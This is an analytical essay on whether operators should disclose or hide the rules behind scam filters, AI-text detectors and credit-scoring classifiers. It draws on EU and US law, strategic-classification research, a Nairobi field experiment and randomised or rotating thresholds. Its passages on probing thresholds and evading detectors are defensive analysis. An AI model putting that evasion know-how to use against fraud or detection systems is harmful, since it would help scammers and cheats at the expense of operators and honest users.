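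An operator can measure its errors without telling anyone, by having staff review a random sample of blocked listings. In the marketplace, staff would find about 73 honest listings in 100 such reviews, give or take nine. But most of the mistakes outside the sample would remain, and reviewers often lack the evidence that would settle a case, such as the seller's receipt.

People can also appeal to an outside body. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases. But an appeal can fail if the platform withholds content from the reviewer. Dawn reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received no content from YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025 and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. Appeals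 Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes with six social media services, later found that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were still unable or unwilling to supply the content needed for an independent review.

Hiding decisions also leads people to suspect the operator when it has done nothing to them. If the marketplace hides listings without notice, about 2,250 honest sellers a day lose their buyers by mistake. Another 4,800 honest sellers get no messages on the first day through ordinary bad luck. Sellers can't tell which group they are in, so if all of them suspected the marketplace, about two would be wrong for every one who was right. The marketplace can't reassure the unlucky sellers without admitting that it hides other sellers' listings.

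### Students and AI-text detectors

Universities use classifiers that estimate whether a student's essay came from an AI model. The student usually can't see the threshold or the features, and may learn of the score only when a teacher makes an accusation. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector, complaining that the company did not explain in detail how it worked. The university also calculated that Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022.

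This secrecy does little to stop a determined cheat. A student who has used AI knows that a detector may check the essay. They can use other detectors as surrogates, rewrite the essay until the scores fall, and submit only one draft to the university. An honest student has no reason to test an essay they wrote themselves, so an accusation comes as a surprise.

More detail about the classifier would not help that student much. If the detector reacted to predictable wording, knowing this would hardly help the student prove that the wording was their own. Earlier drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence. The university can therefore protect students without publishing the threshold, by telling them about the flag before it reaches a conclusion and by accepting evidence that doesn't come from the detector.

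### The duty to give a reason under the DSA

European law already rules out the two most secretive rows of the table for many decisions about online content. Article 17 of the DSA requires companies that host users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content for being illegal or breaking their terms. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets out that this duty covers demotion as well as removal, and that it applies from the date of the restriction at the latest. The marketplace could therefore wait until Sunday to hide a listing, but if it hid the listing on Monday, it could not wait until Sunday to tell the seller. The duty applies only if the company knows the user's electronic contact details.

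The statement must identify the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and mention any use of automated means. This roughly means naming the rule and giving the relevant facts. Article 17 doesn't require the company to reveal the classifier's weights or threshold.

The duty to give reasons has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the law's introductory recitals connect with deliberate manipulation of a service, for example through bots or fake accounts. This is the closest EU law comes to letting platforms withhold reasons for fear of gaming, and it is narrow. A scammer running 500 accounts may fall within it. Someone who posts one fraudulent phone listing probably doesn't, so the marketplace would still have to give that scammer a reason.

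The exception also depends on what the content actually is, but the operator knows only the classifier's score. If the marketplace withholds notice whenever its classifier flags content as bulk spam, it will sometimes fail to notify an honest seller who was entitled to notice. That seller won't know to complain, so the mistake may never be discovered. The operator can reduce the problem by withholding notice only when it has further evidence of manipulation, such as hundreds of linked accounts.

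### Credit decisions and trade secrets

A different law can apply when the hidden decision is about a person rather than a post. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Blocking one phone would rarely qualify, but closing the account of someone who sells for a living might.

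In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, and she could not see how it had led to a refusal. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her adequate information, and another court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

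Under the CJEU's ruling of 27 February 2025, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

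A company can't refuse access merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU's ruling also prevents a country from denying access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's data, not with gaming as such. An operator that fears gaming could claim its threshold as a trade secret, but the authority or court would decide whether to protect it. The GDPR does let countries restrict the right of access by law where that is necessary and proportionate for preventing crime, which may matter more to a bank's fraud team.

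The kind of counterfactuals the court had in mind can reveal a linear model. But a person can demand an explanation only of a decision about their own data, and submitting 21 invented versions of that data would be fraud.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A scammer's request for information about a fraud filter could be an example, though the operator would first have to recognise the scammer. The operator would also need to check that the proposal had become law before relying on it.

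### The AI Act and American credit notices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly excludes financial fraud detection, and doesn't cover ordinary spam filtering or content moderation. Most of the classifiers whose operators worry about gaming therefore fall outside Article 86.

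Article 86 has no exception for fear that people will game the system, but other EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, this may limit its practical effect, because the GDPR already provides much of the same protection.

It is unclear when people can start to use the right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original act. The Digital Omnibus amendments then took effect in July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, marks no change to the article itself. But The National Law Review reported that month that the amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk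 category, a company could argue that the right is postponed too.

American lenders have worked under a more specific rule for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one even if applicants might learn to manipulate it.

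But the lender doesn't have to reveal the threshold or the weights. The regulation's official commentary advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying how or why that counted against the applicant. A fraudster who reads the notice learns that length of residence mattered, but not how many years would have been enough. An honest applicant can at least check whether the lender has the right address.

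## When secrecy makes the classifier less accurate

A refused borrower who gets such a notice still has to guess what to do next. The lender wants fraudsters to have to guess, but if honest borrowers guess wrong, its secrecy causes it to turn away people who would have repaid.

### Setting a rule for people who will react to it

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, people can change their features by spending effort or money, and they do so whenever a favourable decision is worth more to them than what they spend. The operator chooses its rule first. It knows how far people can change their features, and it looks for a rule that will still classify them correctly after they adapt to it.

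In the model, everyone knows the rule. According to Ghalme and colleagues, Hardt's group did not consider secrecy a robust alternative, because rules leak and decisions reveal them.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and the scores follow the normal distribution N(0,1). Applicants who score 0 or more will repay, and the bank approves anyone at or above its threshold. Applicants can use tricks to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay, and to them the loan is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 2 points.

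If the bank publishes a threshold of 0, everyone who starts at −2 or higher gets a loan, including the 47.7% of applicants who start between −2 and 0 and won't repay. If it publishes a threshold of 2, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no errors.

Honest applicants who start between 0 and 2 are already creditworthy, but under this rule they have to raise their scores by 1.28 points on average to prove it. The effort uses up almost two-thirds of what the loan is worth to them. Researchers call this a social burden, and it is an argument against publishing a demanding rule. It also makes secrecy tempting. If the bank set its threshold at 0 and applicants had no idea that scores mattered, nobody would spend effort changing their score and the bank would make no errors.

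### Guessing too low and guessing too high

Applicants usually have some idea of the threshold, though. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 2 secret and applicants believe it is 1.5. Those who start lower raise their scores to 1.5 and stop, while those already between 1.5 and 2 think they are safe and do nothing. The bank refuses them all, including every qualified applicant who started below 2. If applicants believe the threshold is 2.5, those who start at 0.5 or higher make the effort and pass. Those between 0 and 0.5 could have reached 2 but can't reach 2.5, so they give up and the bank refuses them.

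| Bank's threshold | What applicants believe | Qualified applicants refused | Unqualified applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so they change nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | The truth | 0% | 47.7% |
| 2 | The truth | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 47.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing, so they change nothing | 47.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | The truth | 0% | 19.1% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all applicants, half of whom are qualified. Ghalme's group measures the damage as the price of opacity, err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*). Here *f* is the rule the operator uses, *f̂* is the rule people believe it uses, and err is the share of people the operator misjudges after they have adapted. When the threshold is 2 and people believe it is 1.5, the operator misjudges 47.7% of applicants. It would misjudge none if people knew the real threshold, so the price of opacity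 is 47.7%.

A small misunderstanding can cause many errors. Only 4.4% of applicants start between 1.5 and 2, so before anyone adapts, the real rule and the imagined one give different results for very few people. But anyone who changes their score stops as soon as they think it is high enough, so applicants cluster in that range. Ghalme and colleagues call everyone whose result changes in this way the enlargement set.

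In this example, guessing too low does far more harm than guessing too high. An applicant who believes the threshold is 1.99 fails, just as one who believes it is 1.5 does. But if everyone believed it was 2.01, the bank would wrongly refuse only 0.4% of applicants.

In a simulation with the same curve and costs, Ghalme and colleagues let each applicant study a number of other people's scores and decisions before adapting. After about 30 cases, the applicants' estimates of the rule were nearly perfect. But the price of opacity, which started near 50 percentage points, levelled off at about 30 and remained even when applicants studied thousands of cases. Small errors in their estimates may help explain why. If guesses are as likely to be slightly low as slightly high, half of the qualified applicants who need to raise their scores will fall just short, which alone produces an error rate of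 about 24%.

### Who is caught by the secret

People who know a rule will satisfy it if doing so is worth the effort. Keeping the rule secret can therefore stop people who would have passed if it were published, but it cannot help anyone else pass. Secrecy adds an error for each qualified person it stops and removes one for each unqualified person it stops. The resulting change in the error rate, called the price of opacity, is the share of the population who are qualified and stopped minus the share who are unqualified and stopped. Secrecy makes the classifier less accurate if more than half of the people it stops are qualified.

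An operator may not know how many of the results changed by secrecy are new mistakes. But Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy must make the classifier less accurate if it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. If the published rule misjudges 5% of people, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. So if secrecy changes the result for 12%, at least 7% must be new mistakes.

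Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price can also be negative. In the table, a bank that published a threshold of 1.5 would approve 19.1% of applicants by mistake. If it kept the threshold secret and everyone believed it was 2, there would be no errors, so the price would be −19.1 percentage points. This bank could have done equally well by publishing a threshold of 2, but in some cases a secret rule does better than any published one.

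The price of opacity compares a secret rule with a published version of the same rule, but an operator that keeps its rule secret can use a different one from the one it would publish. If the bank knew that applicants believed the threshold was 2.5, it could set the real one at 0 and make no errors. If they believed it was 1.5, its best option would be to approve everyone who reached 1.5, which would reduce its error rate from 47.7% to 19.1%. To do either, the bank would have to know what applicants believe, and it can only guess at that unless it publishes its rule.

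### Loan applicants who learn from their friends

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend money to each other. They chose six features that applicants could change, including the amount requested and how much of their card limit they were using. They trained a classifier with the method of Hardt's group, which assumes that applicants know the rule. They then simulated applicants who had to work out the rule from other people's results.

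When the simulated applicants knew the rule, the classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one facing people who changed nothing. When they had seen only a few other cases, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, the same as if they hadn't adapted at all. The bank had raised its requirements on the assumption that applicants would meet them, but the applicants didn't know how. After seeing 1,024 cases, most changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped too soon, as in the example with a threshold of 2. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 cases, accuracy was still about 4 points lower than when they knew the rule.

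No real borrowers gamed the classifier in this experiment. It used Prosper's own risk scores, not repayments, to label who deserved a loan, so the figures measure agreement with Prosper's judgement. Still, they show that the problem isn't limited to examples with a single score and a hypothetical normal distribution.

The errors affected some applicants more than others. About half of the qualified applicants who had seen few other cases were denied an approval they would have received under a published rule. Prosper also recorded which users were friends, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what particular people would have learned from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one woman would have received a loan if she had left her application alone. Nearly everyone she could observe had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and lost the loan.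 Another applicant could have qualified with an easy change, but she had few connections and wrongly concluded that approval was out of reach. Under a secret rule, approval therefore depends partly on whether applicants know enough people who have borrowed money.

### Paying people to fool an app in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested disclosure on real people in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps that judge them by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded calls, texts, battery use and other behaviour, and worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

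They first measured how easily people could fake each behaviour. In some weeks the app offered a payment, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and they recorded how much people changed their behaviour. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications were easier than incoming ones.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two rules. The standard rule used the behaviour that best predicted income in ordinary weeks. The manipulation-robust rule also accounted for how people would change their behaviour once money depended on it. For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls, penalised outgoing texts and slightly rewarded incoming texts. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the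 penalty for outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with a penalty for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also randomly decided who would see the rule. According to their online appendix, people in the disclosed group received the formula in plain words and a screen with sliders that calculated their payment. People in the hidden group learned only which characteristic the app would predict and what they could earn. Nobody received the hidden version of a challenge after seeing the disclosed version for the same characteristic.

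The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid with accurate information about them, averaged over all the characteristics in the experiment.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rule, but that compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden standard one. This comparison is right for an operator that now relies on a secret standard rule and is considering publishing a robust one instead. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by 11.3%. These figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper and are imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points on the 9.3%.

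So the price of opacity was negative for both rules, partly because the robust rule mostly gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily fake. It didn't rely on qualified people to reach a high threshold, as the bank did with its threshold of 2, so it lost no accuracy when people failed to adapt correctly. Participants also had little chance to learn the hidden rules, because each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas borrowers can compare results for months. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of secrecy before people had much time to learn the rules, when that benefit was probably greatest.

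People without the formula were bad at guessing what it rewarded. Across the experiment, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, although most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With the formula, 75% went in the right direction. Disclosure in Nairobi favoured people who were good with phones, because those at the 90th percentile of skill found it twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as those at the 10th. Prosper's secrecy would instead have favoured people with well-informed friends.

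The experiment shows that an operator can reduce the accuracy it would lose through disclosure before deciding whether to disclose. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it added 86 cents to the typical error, while publishing a robust rule instead added 35 cents. For operators that can't run such an experiment, Björkegren and colleagues tested an alternative, asking 171 people how they thought Kenyans would respond to each payment. The answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule built on the answers predicted one characteristic substantially better than the standard rule did and another about equally well.

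### Why retraining doesn't settle it

Operators often combine secrecy with regular retraining, so that the classifier catches up when people adapt. This failed in a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to make manipulation severe. The first rule relied on a feature that was informative but easy to fake. People faked it, so the retrained rule ignored it. People then had no reason to fake it and stopped, which made it informative again, and the next rule relied on it. The rules had still not settled after 1,000 rounds. Each looked accurate on its training data but did badly in use.

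In a milder simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Leaving out the most easily faked features made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because a feature that people can fake may still contain useful information.

### Borrowers and scammers

The bank wants qualified applicants to succeed, so it gains when they understand the rule. The marketplace gains nothing when scammers understand its rule, because every scam that passes is an error. When a scammer misjudges the threshold and gets blocked, the classifier makes one fewer error. If an operator faced only scammers, secrecy could never add errors, so the price of opacity could never be positive.

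Most operators face both honest and dishonest users, and counting errors equally can mislead them. At its threshold of 2, the marketplace is willing to block about 22 honest listings to stop one more scam. If it explained its rule in detail, all 2,250 honest sellers it wrongly blocks each day might get their listings through. By the marketplace's own valuation, letting through about 100 of the 841 scams it blocks would cancel out that benefit. If more scams than that got through, the explanation would leave the marketplace worse off, even though the classifier made fewer errors in total.

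A bank that loses $1,000 on each bad loan and earns $100 on each good one should publish a lending rule if doing so brings in more than ten good borrowers for each bad one.

### Publishing part of the rule

An operator can publish a safe target while keeping its exact threshold secret. The bank, for example, could promise a loan to anyone who scores at least 2.1. This would help because guessing slightly low is much worse for applicants than guessing slightly high. If applicants aim for 2.1, the only qualified people the bank turns away are those who start between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of all applicants. The bank can still move the threshold anywhere below 2.1 without breaking its promise.

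A safe target also helps scammers, but less than the exact threshold does. In the earlier example, a scammer with only one try earned $112.50 on average without knowing the threshold and almost $200 knowing it. If the marketplace announced that every listing scoring below 1.5 passes, that scammer could post a listing that scores just under 1.5 and earn almost $150. The announcement gives the scammer a little over two-fifths of the extra earnings that knowing the exact threshold would bring, and it gives honest sellers a target they can rely on.

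Vagueness can discourage gaming too, because a cautious person won't spend money or effort on a change that may not work. Björkegren and colleagues note that an operator could exploit this by obscuring its rule, but this would undermine a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are judged. Vagueness also discourages honest users more than professional fraudsters if the honest users are more cautious, since fraudsters can spread the risk over many attempts.

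### Finding out who is being refused

An operator can find out whether its secrecy mainly stops honest users or attackers by repeating the Nairobi experiment on a small scale. The marketplace could give a random half of its blocked sellers a detailed explanation and the other half a bare notice. It would then count how many sellers in each group repost and pass, and how many of those listings lead to buyer complaints. Detailed explanations are worth giving if, with them, more than 22 additional honest listings pass for each additional scam.

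A one-day trial would be too small. If 40 scams passed in one group and 30 in the other, chance alone could account for most of the difference. Over a month at the same daily rates, the difference would be 300, give or take about 45. But scammers in the two groups may talk to each other, which would make the groups' results more alike and the harm from disclosure look smaller than it is. A trial also ends before attackers have time to build tools from what they learned.

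A lender can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would have refused and see whether they repay, which it normally never finds out. If most do, many of its refusals are mistakes. It can then ask refused applicants what they changed before applying and why. If qualified people spent money or effort on changes that made no difference or counted against them, the lender has evidence that secrecy is causing some of those mistakes.

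However, an average can hide a determined attacker. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's approvals. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A survey of typical borrowers would probably have missed him, because almost all of such a lender's customers may be strategic users with one phone and one application. The lender would have had a better chance of finding him by looking for groups of slightly different applications from the same place.

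## Secrets that can be replaced, and limits on probing

The fraudster with 30 SIM cards profited from months of study because the rule he had worked out was still in force when he used it. An operator can make such study less useful by changing its secret before anyone finishes learning it, or more expensive by charging for each attempt. One way to allow quick changes, based on Kerckhoffs's principle, is to publish the design and hide only a key that is easy to replace.

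### A threshold drawn with a key

The marketplace could announce that the threshold for any listing lies between 1 and 3, with every value equally likely. Its software would pick each value by feeding a secret key and some detail of the listing or the seller into a standard cryptographic function. The output looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and detail always produce the same threshold. If the key leaks, the marketplace can generate a new one in seconds without changing anything else.

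A scammer who tunes listings to score just below 2 gets all of them past a fixed threshold of 2, but only half of them past the random one. However, the random threshold blocks 4.15% of honest listings instead of 2.28%, because its low values block many more of them than its high values spare. It also catches only 80.5% of untuned scams instead of 84.1%. Each day, about 1,850 more honest listings are blocked and 36 fewer untuned scams are caught. Since the marketplace is willing to block about 22 honest listings to stop one scam, randomizing the threshold is worthwhile only if more than about 240 tuned scams arrive each day.

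Scammers would then adapt by aiming lower. In the earlier example, where a scam earned $100 for each point of its score, a scammer who had one try and didn't know the threshold could earn at most $112.50 on average. A keyed draw can preserve that limit even though the range is public. The table compares random thresholds with fixed, publicly known ones.

| Threshold | Honest listings blocked per day | Untuned scams blocked per day | Most a scammer can earn on average from one try |
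|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,250 | 841 | $200 |
| Drawn from 1.75 to 2.25 | 2,360 | 839 | $175 |
| Fixed at 1.75 | 3,970 | 894 | $175 |
| Drawn from 1 to 3 | 4,110 | 805 | $112.50 |
| Fixed at 1.125 | 12,900 | 970 | $112.50 |

A fixed threshold would have to block more than three times as many honest listings as one drawn at random from the wide range to hold the scammer to the same earnings. The narrow range blocks even fewer, about 110 honest listings a day. These figures all assume that the scammer gets only one draw.

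### What the draw should depend on

If the software draws a fresh threshold for every submission, the scammer can post again after a rejection. A listing that scores just below 2 has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If accounts cost $5 each, the scammer does best by aiming for a score of about 2.7 and losing a little over five accounts for each success. That earns about $242 after paying for the accounts, more than the scammer could get from a fixed threshold of 2.

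A randomised classifier that judges an input correctly with probability *p* will do so *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*, so an attacker can keep resubmitting the input in the hope of an error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting, the defence did worse with fresh noise each time than when it reused the same noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

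If the operator ties the random draw of the threshold to the listing's content, a scammer can't get a new threshold by resubmitting the same listing. But adding a comma produces a new draw. The operator can prevent this by tying the draw to coarser details, such as the category and price band. Then all similar listings share a threshold, and one scammer can find it and tell the others.

If the draw is tied to the account, edits and reposts no longer help a scammer, who needs another account to get another draw. The strength of the protection then depends roughly on the price of an account. One account in ten has a threshold above 2.8, so finding one takes ten accounts on average, which cost $50 at $5 each or $2,000 at $200 each. The scammer can then keep posting from that account until buyers complain.

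Honest sellers can draw low thresholds too. An account with a threshold of 1 has 15.9% of its honest listings blocked, compared with 0.13% for an account with a threshold of 3. The operator can add the month to the function's inputs so that the same sellers don't always have low thresholds, but this also gives scammers a new draw each month. It can also protect established sellers by drawing their thresholds from a narrower range, but then most of the wrongly blocked listings will belong to newcomers.

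Strict draws do less harm if they send a listing to a reviewer instead of blocking it. With a range from 1 to 3, reviewers would get about 4,900 listings a day. At 30 seconds per listing and $15 an hour, the reviews would cost about $610 a day.

### Publishing the odds

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) found that a defender can do better by publishing how often it uses each threshold than by hiding this. In their model, the attacker chooses how strong an attack to make, such as how many passwords to try per second, and the defender chooses the threshold that triggers an inspection. In one version of the game, both sides choose without seeing the other's plan. In another, the defender publishes the probability of each threshold and hides only which one is currently in use.

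Lisý and colleagues worked out both versions for 34 sets of error rates from a real network intrusion detector. Compared with the best single threshold, random thresholds cut the defender's costs by an average of 15% (ranging from 5% to 20%) when the odds were published and 9% when they were not. A defender can set its published odds so that a weak attack is the most profitable one, and an attacker who knows the odds will then choose it. In the paper's most detailed example, the attack was less than half as strong as it would have been against the best single threshold.

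The strict draws in that case also caused many false alarms. The defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged nearly 80% of harmless events. A marketplace that did the same would block more than 10,000 honest listings a day from that threshold alone. An intrusion detector can tolerate this better because its false alarms lead to inspections rather than blocks. Raising the attacker's penalty for getting caught reduced the need for strict draws, and a high enough penalty stopped the attacks altogether. The marketplace could raise its own penalty by making accounts more expensive.

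*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also concludes that the defender must randomise, and that the defender needs only simple rules that set a threshold on the attacker's benefit. For the marketplace, that would mean setting thresholds on how much a listing could earn a scammer, rather than on how closely it resembles past scams.

### Mixing whole models

An operator can also choose at random between different classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for this: no single fixed classifier is the most robust against every possible attack. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) shows that adding randomness during both training and use made random forests harder to evade on spam and intrusion data.

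*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) is less encouraging. It proves that if the operator can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it from its decisions. Choosing randomly between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate, but only on inputs where the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs and the operator picks between them by tossing a coin, the attacker's best copy still predicts 95% of decisions. In the paper's model, an attack built to fool one of the classifiers also succeeds 95% of the time.

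Two good classifiers can't disagree much, because whenever they disagree about whether a listing is a scam, one of them is wrong. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in a test on emails from Enron, where they trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features. Mixing them hindered copying at first, but with more training data the two became more alike and the benefit faded. They recommend an even mix against attacks aimed at a particular classifier, but usually the more accurate classifier alone against indiscriminate attacks such as most spam. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) similarly finds that the best policy with two classifiers is either an even mix or the better one alone, and that the mix is better only if both are about equally vulnerable.

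The benefit of a random threshold does not contradict these results, even though classifiers with thresholds of 1 and 3 disagree about only 16% of the marketplace's listings. Vorobeychik and Li assume that an attacker's input is no more likely than an ordinary one to fall where the classifiers disagree, whereas a scammer who tunes listings to score just below 2 puts every one of them there. Random thresholds therefore help against people who adjust their inputs to score just below the threshold, but not against those who ignore it.

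In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) hide much more than a threshold. To recognise ten kinds of object, for example, they train many small models. For each model, they randomly divide the ten kinds into two groups and teach it to tell the groups apart. The record of these groupings is the secret key. Each kind produces its own pattern of answers across the models, and the system names the kind whose pattern is closest to the answers it gets, or declines to answer if none is close. An attacker who knows the training data and the training method still can't rebuild the models without the key.

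Shi and colleagues prove that this system is hard to fool if no altered image reliably fools a small model whose grouping is unknown. The proof covers only attackers who choose all their probes in advance. In tests, the system also resisted an attacker who adjusted the probes over ten rounds, although these tests counted a refusal to answer as a success for the defence. Many photographs could be altered so that the small models treated them as frogs, which weakens the proof's main assumption. The models may have learned to recognise frogs whatever the grouping.

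A scam filter can't use this method directly. It has only two classes, scam and honest, and there is only one way to separate them, so there is no grouping to hide. The operator would first have to divide its listings into many kinds, and then review the ones the system declined to judge.

Lucas and colleagues question whether randomness made earlier defences work. They replaced the changing noise in three randomised defences with fixed noise, then attacked both versions with full knowledge of the model. Two of the defences were about as robust as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and using three restored it fully. So most of the robustness came from other parts of the defences, and the rest required only a few noise patterns.

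### Noise near the boundary

Some operators worry more about a rival copying their model than about anyone evading it. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) protects against copying by giving unreliable answers near the decision boundary, where copying attacks concentrate their probes. The software shifts each feature slightly up and down, and treats the input as sensitive if any shift would flip the decision. For sensitive inputs, it gives the true answer only 53.5% of the time at the strictest setting. It stores each answer, so repeating a query doesn't help.

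In tests with up to 20,000 probes, this defense cut the copy's agreement with the original near the boundary by up to 12%. More than 80% of answers stayed correct in three of the four tests. After a certain point, sending more probes did not improve the copy.

Suppose the marketplace operator tossed a coin for every score between 1.9 and 2.1. It would block about 295 honest listings a day that used to pass and allow about 240 that it used to block, so honest sellers would lose little overall. A scammer would also lose little, because scoring just under 1.9 instead of just under 2 gives up only $10 of the $200. Zheng and colleagues designed the method to defend against copying and left evasion for future work.

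### Changing the secret on a schedule

If attackers need *d* days to relearn a secret and the operator changes it every *r* days, the secret protects the system for min(*d*, *r*)/*r* of the time. When relearning takes two days, a weekly change protects the system 29% of the time and a monthly change 7%. By this formula, a change every two days would protect it all the time. But the formula assumes that attackers know either all of the secret or none of it, and a scammer halfway through a search already does better than one who has just begun.

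The relearning time depends on how quickly the operator returns its decisions. If a scammer can finish the seven-probe search for a fixed threshold in six hours, changing the threshold weekly keeps it secret less than 4% of the time. If each decision arrives a day late, the same search takes the full week. But a scammer who posts 127 probes at once can find the threshold in a day, so it stays secret only 14% of the time. Those probes cost about $318, which several scammers can split. An operator can use the pile-up test to estimate the relearning time for its own classifier.

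Knowing the old threshold can shorten the search for the new one. If scammers also know that the threshold never moves by more than 0.25, they search a range of 0.5 instead of 2, which saves two of the seven probes. The operator can prevent this by drawing each new threshold from the whole range, independently of the old one.

A retrained model tends to miss many of the same scams as its predecessor. If the two models' scores for scams have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a scam that got past the old model has about a 73% chance of getting past the new one, compared with 16% for scams in general. The scammer may therefore not need to search for another scam that works. A new key contains no information about the last one, so keys are much better suited to rotation than models.

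The operator also needs time to notice an attack and retrain. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that shortening this time matters as much as delaying the attacker. They warn that an attacker who probes a complex or randomised classifier can learn so much about honest inputs that later attacks look just like them, which makes the attacks hard to detect and the model hard to repair. They propose hiding which features are important. The marketplace might, for example, leave shared devices out of its classifier and monitor how often they appear among the listings it allows. A sudden rise would show that scammers had got past the classifier and give the operator something to retrain on. Until then, leaving the feature out would make the classifier less accurate.

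Frequent changes also make the marketplace less predictable for honest sellers. A seller whose listing passed on Monday may have an identical one blocked on Tuesday, and the reviewer handling the appeal needs to know which threshold applied on each day.

### Making each probe cost more

The operator can slow down relearning by making probes expensive, but most ways of doing this also burden honest sellers. The table gives rough estimates for a fixed threshold of 2. It assumes that blocked accounts are still closed, at a cost of $5 each, and that 5,000 honest people open accounts each day, 2% of whom can't or won't complete an identity check.

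| Measure | Effect on a scammer looking for the threshold | Cost to honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Three listings a day per account | Stepping up from 1 on a single account takes up to 43 days; halving across several accounts is no slower | People with many things to sell must wait |
| Identity check that costs $200 to fake | Halving costs $700 instead of $17.50 | 100 newcomers a day give up |
| $20 deposit, lost if the marketplace blocks the listing | Halving costs $87.50 | Sellers lose $45,000 a day through false positives |
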